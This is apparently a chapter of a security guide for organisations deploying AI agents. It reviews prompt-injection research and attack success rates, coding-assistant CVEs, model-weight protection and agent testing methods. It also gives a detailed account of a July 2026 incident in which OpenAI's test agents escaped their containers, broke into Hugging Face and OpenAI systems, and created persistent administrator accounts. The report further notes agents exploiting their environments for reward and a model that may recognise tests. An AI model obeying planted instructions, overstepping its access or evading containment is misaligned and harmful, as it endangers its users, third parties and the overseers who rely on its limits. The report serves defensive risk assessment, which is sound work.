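Many developers let a coding assistant run commands on their own computers. Liu and colleagues tested two popular assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with 314 attacks hidden in the kind of rule file that developers download to guide an assistant. They recorded the commands that the assistants ran. Success rates ranged from 41 to 84 percent.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), breaks the results down by the attacker's purpose, using the categories of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE. When Cursor chose the model automatically, 62.7 percent of the attacks designed to secure lasting access succeeded, as did 71 percent of those designed to gain higher rights on the machine. Copilot's rates were generally 20 to 30 percent lower than Cursor's. The versions tested date from mid-2025,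 and both products have changed a great deal since then.

All these rates assume that the developer has already imported a malicious file. As one measure of how likely that is, Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 agent skills in public directories by the security company Snyk. It found critical security problems in 13.4 percent of them, including credential theft and backdoors, which are hidden ways back into a machine. Snyk sells security tools, so it may benefit from reporting problems. The figure also counts skills rather than downloads, and popular skills may be safer than obscure ones.

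Researchers have also found flaws in the assistants themselves. The table lists three CVE entries for Cursor, each fixed in a newer version.

| Entry | Affected versions | Access the assistant had | What the flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-61591 | 1.7 and earlier | Outside MCP servers and a command line | An outsider could run commands with the user's full rights |
| CVE-2026-31854 | Before 2.0 | Web pages and a command line | A website could get the assistant to run commands without approval |
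| CVE-2026-22708 | Before 2.3 | A command line limited to an approved list | Some commands ran even when the list was empty |

Liu and colleagues give no severity scores for these flaws. Scores for the same flaw can differ, as they did for EchoLeak, and a general score doesn't show what "the user's full rights" allow on a particular computer. A student with one practice project might lose an afternoon's work in an attack, while a developer whose laptop holds a token for the live database, as at PocketOS, could lose the company's records.

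A flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-62222, let an ordinary permission undermine a safeguard. The assistant could edit project files, including one that determined whether its commands needed approval, and hidden text could lead it to change that setting. Listing the permission as "edits project files" in an inventory would not reveal this risk, so the owner also needs to check whether any of those files control the agent.

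An assistant without access to the command line is less dangerous, but Liu and colleagues found that it could still write harmful commands into a program that the developer might later run.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents gained control of servers at Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. No outside attacker was involved. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, but it didn't know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

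OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and went looking for them. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this activity. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

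The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They then used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, along with unknown flaws in the company's own systems, to extend their access step by step. OpenAI's technical report lists what they reached at Hugging Face:

- They ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained root access, meaning full administrator rights, on at least one machine.
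- They obtained credentials for the company's cloud services, private network, code repositories and messaging platform.
- They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.
- They gained administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one system. This took less than 13 hours from the first code they ran on a single server.

The agents also entered four accounts on four other services. In a separate part of the episode, they broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

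In that part of the episode, access also outlasted individual sessions. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### What investigators did not find

A tampered model on Hugging Face could have reached every company that downloaded it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. The agents modified one private code repository, but the change never went into a release.

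At first, Hugging Face couldn't say whether the agents had reached customers' data. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appear to relate to the security tests, and read no customer records except technical data about search queries. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data or its products.

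As far as Hugging Face's staff could tell, the agents also did not try to destroy anything in its cloud. Staff member Adrien Carreira said that every destructive cloud command the agent sent was in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. This record is reassuring about these agents' aims, but it is weak evidence of what someone else could have done with the same access.

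These findings come mainly from the two companies. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But the extent of the security compromise was outside their remit, and nearly all their data covered a single week in July. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that researchers later traced hijacked accounts and probing of the site back to May.

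Hugging Face has fixed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The maker of the package service has fixed the flaw in that service, and OpenAI has shut down the experimental model.

The incident shows a limit of the access inventory. A list of the agents' permissions would have included a command line and a way to install packages, but not Hugging Face. Most agents can reach only what their tools and credentials allow, but a model that can discover new flaws can also reach whatever those flaws expose, and nobody can list those flaws in advance.

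OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and a task that called for breaking into software, so an office assistant is unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. But the tendency may be more general. Axios reports that agents in one training run increasingly exploited their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards after doing so. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

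### The same agent in three environments

The harm from remote control or process compromise depends heavily on where the agent runs. A container is a closed-off environment with its own files and programs, but it shares the core of the machine's operating system. An ordinary user account can open its owner's files and run programs but can't change the system itself. An administrator account can change nearly everything, including security software and other people's accounts.

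Version C of the invented firm's office assistant can use the web, send mail, edit files and run commands. It could run in any of the three. The ratings use the same scale as before. The container in this example holds one copied file and has no passwords, shared folders or network connection, so the assistant is much less useful there.

| Where version C runs | Remote control | Process compromise |
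|---|---|---|
| Isolated container | Low. An outsider has no connection to the container, and little to find in it. | Low. The assistant can stop only the container's own programs, provided the container has a limited share of the laptop's computing power. |
| Employee's ordinary account | High. An outsider gets the employee's files, mail and access to 12,000 customer records. | Medium. The assistant can stop the employee's programs and slow down the laptop. |
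| IT administrator's account | High. An outsider can also create accounts, switch off security software and reach the servers. | High. The assistant can stop programs that the whole firm uses. |

Remote control is already rated high when the outsider has only an ordinary account, because that account gives access to the shared records. Administrator rights make it worse because an outsider who can alter logs and create accounts is much harder to find and remove. The rating scale doesn't show this difference.

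Tests and incidents support the distinction between the first two rows. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined agents that look for security weaknesses on their owners' behalf. Three of them had no sandbox, so an attacker who took over one of these agents also took over its host machine. In Li and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Anthropic's agent ran in a container, which isolated a downloaded file from the rest of the computer as long as the container wasn't breached.

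An agent without administrator rights can still take advantage of the user's. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent changed one of the user's settings files in a way that could have caused damage later, when the user ran a command as administrator. In another test, where the agent could alter the system directly, it deleted a critical system file when told to.

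The protection a container provides depends on what the agent can reach from inside it. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents gained root access in a container that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal says its platform and the isolation between customers held. But that isolation did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents had an internet connection from the container and used the container as a base for their attack.

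Isolation can also fail. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained root access to the machine running their container, then moved through the connected systems. The low ratings in the table therefore depend on the agent staying inside its container, which is a safer assumption for an office assistant than for a model being tested on its hacking ability.

### How little is known about process compromise

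Researchers have measured process compromise much less directly than theft or takeover. One example attack in the MCP Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, tries to make the agent end a running process. This tests whether the agent obeys, but it is a weak measure of harm, which depends on the program. A user can restart a music player, whereas ending a clinic's appointment system affects everyone in the waiting room.

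Lupinacci and colleagues came closer in their early experiments. Before settling on the remote-control program, they had agents install a program that used as much of the computer's processing capacity as it could. They saw no clear difference between the two programs in how the agents behaved or how often the attacks succeeded. This suggests that an agent that installs one kind of harmful program will also install another. But the paper gives no separate success rates for the early experiments, and it doesn't measure how much other programs slowed down.

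In *Your AI, My Shell*, 83 percent of attacks in ATT&CK's "impact" category succeeded against Cursor. The category includes destroying data as well as stopping services and overloading machines, so the figure isn't a success rate for process compromise alone.

The clearest real case occurred at OpenAI days before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in its test environment used an internal package service so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. Nobody had told them to disable it, and the outage didn't help them, since they depended on the service. They had permission to use it, apparently with no limit on how much. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, after finding that agents had also gained administrator access to it.

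An agent can cause this kind of overload without a command line. Any agent that can send requests to a shared service can send too many, especially if hundreds of copies run at once. A firm that rates the risk of process compromise as low because its assistant can't stop programs should still check what happens to the booking system or database when the assistant keeps repeating a failed request.

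Public records probably miss many such cases, because a restart often solves the problem and staff may blame an ordinary crash. More serious cases can end up in another category. For example, the PocketOS deletion also took down the reservation system, but most accounts describe it as data loss.

Without reliable rates, an owner can learn more by listing the programs on the agent's machine that its account can stop or slow down, including any that other people depend on, and finding out how long each takes to restart. An hour's outage may hold up only one employee if it affects a design program, but it could close a shop if it affects the till.

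## Leakage of private model data

Leakage of private model data, the last of the six harms, is the hardest to rate because the data can be a product name that is harmless to reveal or files that cost a developer tens of millions of dollars to produce.

### What counts, from least to most serious

In the table, hidden reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and the developer may keep this text from users. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model.

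| Private model data | Who a leak harms | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Hardly anyone, though it may help an attacker plan | Any answer or tool call |
| Settings, such as filters and usage limits | The operator, whose defences become easier to study | Read access to configuration files |
| Hidden reasoning | The developer, and users whose data it repeats | Access to the reasoning or to logs that store it |
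| Memorised training data | The people the data describes, and its owners | Permission to question the model |
| Fine-tuning data | The organisation that supplied it, and its customers or staff | Permission to question the adapted model, or read access to the training files |
| Unreleased plans and methods | The developer | Read access to internal documents, code and chat |
| Weights | The developer, and possibly the public | Access to the servers that store or run the model |

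This order is a judgement, and the middle of it is debatable. A person is harmed more when a chatbot reveals their home address than when a rival learns the developer's plans, but plans rank higher because their loss can affect more people. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that leaked research methods could end a developer's lead and sometimes make dangerous abilities easier to build.

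An ordinary deployed agent can't leak the weights of the model it calls. It sends text to the provider and gets text back, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes one developer that says it offers access this way so that weights and source code "remain controlled". Even version C of the invented firm's assistant, which runs under an administrator's account, can't reach the weights.

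If a company runs the model on its own machines, an agent with a command line might be able to open the file that holds the weights. Another copy does no harm if the developer has already published them, but a version that the company has fine-tuned on its own records deserves protection. An agent inside an AI laboratory is the most serious case, since it may share a network with unpublished weights and work under a researcher's account.

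### What the model-name test measures

The MCP Security Bench tests only the first row of the table. Zhang and colleagues checked the log to see whether an agent had filled in an unnecessary field in a tool for the name of the agent's model. Agents did so in 76.5 percent of tests on average, and GPT-5 in 98.75 percent.

In the paper's example, the agent enters "Claude", which doesn't identify the version. The log check tests whether the field has an entry, so a wrong name would presumably count as a leak too.

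The test included no requests for valuable secrets, so these rates don't show that agents give them away. An agent has little reason to treat its model's name as confidential, and a tool may not run if a field is empty. GPT-5 almost never obeyed a malicious tool that posed as the user, so its readiness to fill in a form is a poor predictor of how it responds to harmful requests.

The test does show that agents tend to supply whatever information a tool requests, whether or not the task requires it. Another unnecessary field might request a client's diagnosis. Jia and colleagues' malicious tools obtained whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues caution that blocking a call with an unnecessary field can make the tool fail, and suggest cleaning the value before passing it on. Software could replace a model's name with a neutral placeholder, for example.

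### Training data that a model remembers

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. Google warns that these parts can include names, addresses and other personal details. Someone with access to the model can obtain them without access to the original files.

A developer can scan answers for passages copied word for word from the training data, but Google cites research showing that this may not be enough. Google also describes membership inference, in which someone works out whether a particular person's data was used in training. This can do harm even if the model repeats none of the data. If a clinic for a stigmatised illness fine-tunes a model on its patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was among them also learns that person's diagnosis.

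Google gives no rates for memorisation, and a rate for one model would be a weak guide to another trained on different data. A company that uses a general model can't inspect what the developer trained it on, but it does control its own fine-tuning data.

If the 40-person firm fine-tunes a model on its 12,000 customer records, the model may memorise some of them. The assistant could then reveal those records even after the firm removes its access to the shared folders. Deleting a customer from the database wouldn't remove that customer from the model, and the database's row and column restrictions wouldn't apply to what the model had memorised. The firm can avoid this problem by keeping the records only in the database and letting the agent look them up one at a time, since an administrator can still limit each lookup. A company that needs fine-tuning for tone or format can often use invented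 records.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method, because laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude in breach of its terms.

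In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed a later campaign of over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At its peak, that campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 850 per account each day. The February accounts had averaged roughly 670 exchanges each in total.

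The figures come from the company making the accusation, which competes with the laboratories it names. They also count exchanges, so they don't show how much the rivals' models improved. Anthropic's newest models may also be a target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the only one that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models was a distillation case.

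Hidden reasoning is especially useful for this kind of copying because it shows how a model reached its answer. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's article, says that the Alibaba campaign targeted Claude's reasoning.

The harm falls mainly on the developer, but Anthropic argues that the public is at risk too, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyber-attacks. Customers can also become involved without knowing it. ClawBeat reports that the campaigns used illegally obtained API keys (the passwords programs use to access a paid service) and that some laboratories bought users' transcripts from resellers. A firm could therefore pay for someone else's distillation if its agent leaves a key in a public folder, or have its conversations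 sold if it buys model access through an unfamiliar reseller.

Limiting an agent's file access does not help prevent distillation, because the attacker needs only the model outputs that every customer gets. Only the provider can notice thousands of accounts behaving alike.

### Why weights are worth the most

The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on model weights because they are the product of everything a developer spent on computing, data and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs, can run the model unmonitored for a fraction of a cent per page, and can remove any safeguards.

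RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Developers can't recall leaked copies. They may not even know about a leak, because a thief can copy weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek points out. A bank that has built its own fraud-detection model faces a smaller version of this problem, since a criminal with the weights could study how the model recognises fraud.

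RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, identified 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each should probably stop. The last column gives a few of RAND's measures for each level. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, a log of who opened what |
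| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers only, tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

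In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Spending more on one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A forgotten copy on a poorly protected server makes the defences around the main copy irrelevant, much as the stray token did at PocketOS.

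### What laboratories have said since

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protections called the ASL-3 Standard. Despite the similar name, the standard belongs to Anthropic's own scale. It includes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. In its longer report on the standard, Anthropic wrote that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

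The most distinctive control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the weights' size, which RAND estimates at terabytes for the largest models. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than 18 days, and the security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

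In 2025, Anthropic described this control as preliminary. It expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would struggle to finish before being detected. RAND's experts had argued heatedly over this idea. Some called it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and disruptive. Anthropic's experience doesn't settle the argument, though the company says setting the limits forced it to learn how data leaves its systems.

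Limits on outgoing data don't protect research methods, which can be conveyed in very little data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to give one away. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. An internal agent that can search every team's documents and chat works against this, because it can gather the divided knowledge in one context.

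Anthropic's 2025 announcement covers staff, computers and network traffic, but doesn't specify what the company's own AI agents may access. This omission has mattered more since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. A laboratory can't assume its agents will stay within the access it meant to give them.

Some existing controls would also work for agents. RAND observes that most people who use a model's weights don't need to read the weights file, so a laboratory can give them an interface that runs the model and returns only results. An agent that helps with experiments could use the same interface. A rule requiring approval from two people protects the weights only if an agent can't supply one of the approvals.

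Limits on how many staff can access model weights also need adjusting to account for agents. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access. If a laboratory authorises 30 people and each runs 20 agents under their own account, 600 agents have access too.

In 2026, Anthropic proposed that the US government require developers to secure their model weights and infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal also includes penalties for false statements and at least one independent evaluator for each developer. Until such a law exists, customers and the public depend mostly on what developers choose to disclose.

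### Whether users should know which model they are using

Developers and operators may keep a model's identity private to hide their choice of supplier from competitors or to make attacks harder. Models differ in the attacks they resist, so an attacker who knows the exact version can choose a method that has worked on it before. RAND accepts that laboratories hold some security information they can't responsibly publish.

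The same differences between models are a reason to tell users and auditors which model an agent runs. Without knowing this, an auditor can't apply published test results to the agent. A supplier that switches models without telling anyone also changes its customers' risk, even if the new model is an upgrade, as GPT-5.6 was. The model's identity matters to victims too, since Hugging Face at first couldn't tell which model had attacked its servers.

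The case for disclosure is stronger for a model's name and version. Agents gave this name to a tool in about three-quarters of the benchmark's tests, so hiding it from users would do little to stop an attacker. An operator can publish the version and announce changes in advance without revealing anything else.

Settings and hidden reasoning need more caution, because an attacker or a competitor could exploit them. Auditors still need to see them, because an agent that notices a tampered file may mention it only in its reasoning. The operator can show them to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors don't usually need a copy of the weights, since they can test the model through the kind of restricted interface that a laboratory gives its staff.

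## Testing how often an agent can be misled

An access inventory shows how much harm a misled agent could do, but not how easily someone could mislead it. Testers estimate the latter by planting misleading content where the agent will read it and measuring the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### How to test before granting access

It is safest to test an agent in a copy of its planned deployment, with the same model, software and permissions but invented data and accounts. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for personal agents. The researchers plant secrets that exist nowhere else, so any that appear in a reply or a tool call must have leaked. They also host their own web pages for the agent to read and record every tool call. An attack succeeds if a planted secret leaks, if the agent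 does something the test's rules forbid, or if harm occurs after the attacker has stopped supplying content. The last condition covers poisoned memories, which a test of single sessions would miss.

The tester should plant content in the sources the agent reads, which the inventory lists along with who can write to each. The attacks can come from a published test suite or a specialist firm.

Testers should also run each task without an attack, as Nguyen, Guo and colleagues did in *INFUSE* (2026), a test of agents that work through a command line. Otherwise, testers can't distinguish an agent that resisted an attack from one that failed to finish the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models tested, at 3.2 percent, but many of its runs stopped early because they hit a spending limit. The researchers warn against reading its score as robustness.

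The tester has to decide in advance what will count as proof that an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues used scripts that looked for traces such as a changed password file, and also had a language model read the log of each run. The average success rate was 15.4 percent according to the scripts and 19.6 percent according to the model. The model tended to miss attacks that human reviewers counted as successful, while a panel of three models agreed closely with the reviewers.

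One run per attack isn't enough, because agents don't behave the same way every time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that had already worked, and many failed against the same model. A test that finds no successful attacks also needs a large sample. If the true success rate were 1 percent, a tester would need about 300 independent attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

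The owner should test the whole agent, not just the model inside it. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their basic set-up and replayed them with the same models in two commercial products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 22 percent succeeded again. Some of that drop may be chance, since attacks often fail on a second try, but a rate measured in one product is a poor guide to the rate in another. For the same reason, the owner should repeat the test after any change of model, software or permissions.

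Developers test separately for how often an agent oversteps with no attacker involved, which planted attacks don't measure. Good results on these tests also need to be read with caution. OpenAI writes of its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and advises reading the results alongside its findings on whether the model recognises that it is in a test.

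### What the MCP Security Bench measured

For the MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues collected 304 working tools from 25 MCP servers and wrote 65 user tasks that need them, such as finding Californian national parks with hiking trails. They made 405 attack tools by altering the names, descriptions, input fields or responses of the genuine ones. They combined the tasks and attack tools with six attack goals to produce 2,000 test cases of twelve attack types.

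Across ten models, the attacks succeeded 40.35 percent of the time on average. Averages for individual models ranged from 20 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) to 61 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1).

An agent that refused to do anything would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but be useless, so the benchmark also measures the share of users' tasks that the agent completes while under attack. The combined score is that share multiplied by (1 − ASR). GPT-5 completed 84.33 percent of tasks and had an ASR of 37.17 percent, so its score is 0.8433 × 0.6283, or 53 percent.

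| Model | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.9% | 52.5% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 60.9% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 19.7% | 27.4% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend the combined score for choosing between models. But DeepSeek-V3.1 scores slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B because it finished more work, even though attacks on it succeeded far more often. That trade-off might suit someone whose agent looks up hiking trails. If the agent can open 12,000 customer records, one successful attack could do more harm than hundreds of unfinished tasks, so the owner should look at the attack success and task completion rates separately.

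Results also vary widely between attack types. GPT-5 gave away its model's name in 98.75 percent of the tests of that attack alone, but obeyed a tool posing as its user in 0.33 percent. Three of the twelve attack types aim only to reveal the model's name, which is nearly harmless. Without those three, GPT-5's average falls from 37 to about 21 percent, and the average for all ten models falls from 40 to about 35 percent.

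An owner should therefore find the attack type that matches the deployment. A firm that vets its tools but lets the agent read outsiders' documents would care most about instructions hidden in retrieved text. That attack succeeded 75 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1, 30 percent against GPT-5 and never against five of the other models. But every rate for this type is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests that each comes from as few as 20 tests.

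The benchmark scores most attacks by what changed inside a test workspace. Since a phone number copied to another local file counts as stolen, the rate can't show whether blocking outgoing data would have prevented the loss. A user's task counts as complete if the agent called the right tools, regardless of the quality of its answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and all faced the same prepared attacks. A real attacker could change a failed attack and try again.

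### Results from 2026

AgentDojo, the source of the banking results described earlier, shares some of these limits. It gives the agent separate tools for each application, such as mail or banking, and a fixed set of tasks. This makes it more useful for comparing two defences under identical conditions than for predicting how an agent with a command line will behave. A defence that scores well against AgentDojo's standard attacks may also fail against attackers who adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which such attackers got past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

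The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. Participants could see the agent's conversation, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and could revise an attack after watching it fail. To succeed, they usually also had to leave no sign of the attack in the agent's final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

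The 0.5 percent is a share of all attempts, including rough first drafts, so it describes a careless attacker who sends one message. Counting by scenario better describes a patient attacker, and by that count Claude Opus 4.5 looks much weaker, because participants found at least one working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios. The researchers reasonably regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the agent, since real outsiders know far less about their target.

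Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also opened a public contest to attack finished agent products, which will test both the models and the software around them.

Gray Swan used the competition entries to build a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that work on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

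| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic chose what to publish, and conditions may have differed between developers. For example, in 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs, a safety filter passed the request to an older Claude model, as it would for a customer. The attack success rate was about equally low for both models.

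Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for coding and zero for other tool use. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so these results are for the previous version.

Attackers in this benchmark couldn't adapt to the model they were attacking. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. An owner reading a system card should look for results from this kind of test and check whether they include safeguards that the owner's deployment will have.

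How often an agent is misled also depends on how the attack reaches it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks placed directly in the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. The second result is the relevant one for an agent that reads mail.

In independent tests with prepared attacks, success rates still vary widely between models. *INFUSE*, published in October, reports rates from 3.2 to 41.9 percent across 19 models. The November paper *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that write compliance documents, reports 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent for the much older GPT-4o, and more than 83 percent for three small open models. Only 2 percent of the attempts to extract data from Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, so other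 kinds of attack succeeded more often than its 10.7 percent average.

### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions, including an attacker's. Their table gives this some support, with a correlation of about 0.81 across the ten models between tasks completed and attacks that succeeded (1 would be a perfect correlation). GPT-5 is the clear exception, as it completed the second-highest share of tasks but had a below-average attack success rate.

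The correlation also comes partly from the test's design. An agent must call tools correctly to complete either the user's task or the attacker's, so a model that is bad at this will fail at both. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate, but it completed only about a third of its users' tasks.

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument, which they call the "Paradox of Capability". They hid instructions in tool descriptions and tested eight models. Attacks succeeded 99.7 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 72.3 percent against Qwen3 32B, the most resistant. The researchers attribute some of the failed attacks on Qwen to its inability to follow complicated instructions. But Qwen completed 98 percent of its users' requests, more than Claude 4 Sonnet did, so lack of skill can't fully explain its resistance. GPT-4o, which the researchers treat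 as the most capable model, was also the oldest of the eight.

Newer evidence mostly contradicts the claim that more capable models are easier to mislead. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be misled less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be chance. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the most capable model was the hardest to mislead and the least capable was the easiest. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark.

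*INFUSE* offers a cleaner comparison because three of its models each completed 92.5 percent of the tasks when not under attack. Attacks succeeded 12.6 percent of the time against GPT-5.4, 26.3 percent against GPT-5 and 41.9 percent against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues do describe the mechanism that the paradox predicts, with GPT-5 often mistaking a planted instruction for a legitimate step in its task and carrying it out. However, attacks succeeded only about half as often against its successor, GPT-5.4.

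Capability therefore doesn't determine vulnerability among current models, although a very weak model may seem safe because it can't complete tasks. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more. Without testing, an owner can't assume that an upgrade or a smaller model will be safer.

### Why a low rate still matters

If an attack has probability *p* of success on each exposure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 percent, 200 exposures give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent, which is much lower but still not close to zero.

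An exposure occurs only when the agent reads hostile content, not with every message or task. Suppose the 40 employees of the invented firm each have an assistant that reads 50 outside emails a day, and one email in 10,000 carries an attack. In a year of 250 working days, the assistants read 500,000 emails and meet 50 attacks. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 39 percent if each has a 1 percent chance of success, and about 5 percent if each has a 0.1 percent chance. Nobody knows the true share of hostile emails, and if it were ten times higher, the 5 percent figure would also rise to about 39 percent.

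Real exposures aren't independent. An attack that fails against an agent once is likely to fail again if nothing changes, so repetition adds less than the formula predicts. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6 percent of the time with one attempt, which would imply 8.6 percent for 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 6.5 percent. The gap was much larger for the older Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Shade succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200, whereas success within 200 independent attempts would have been almost certain.

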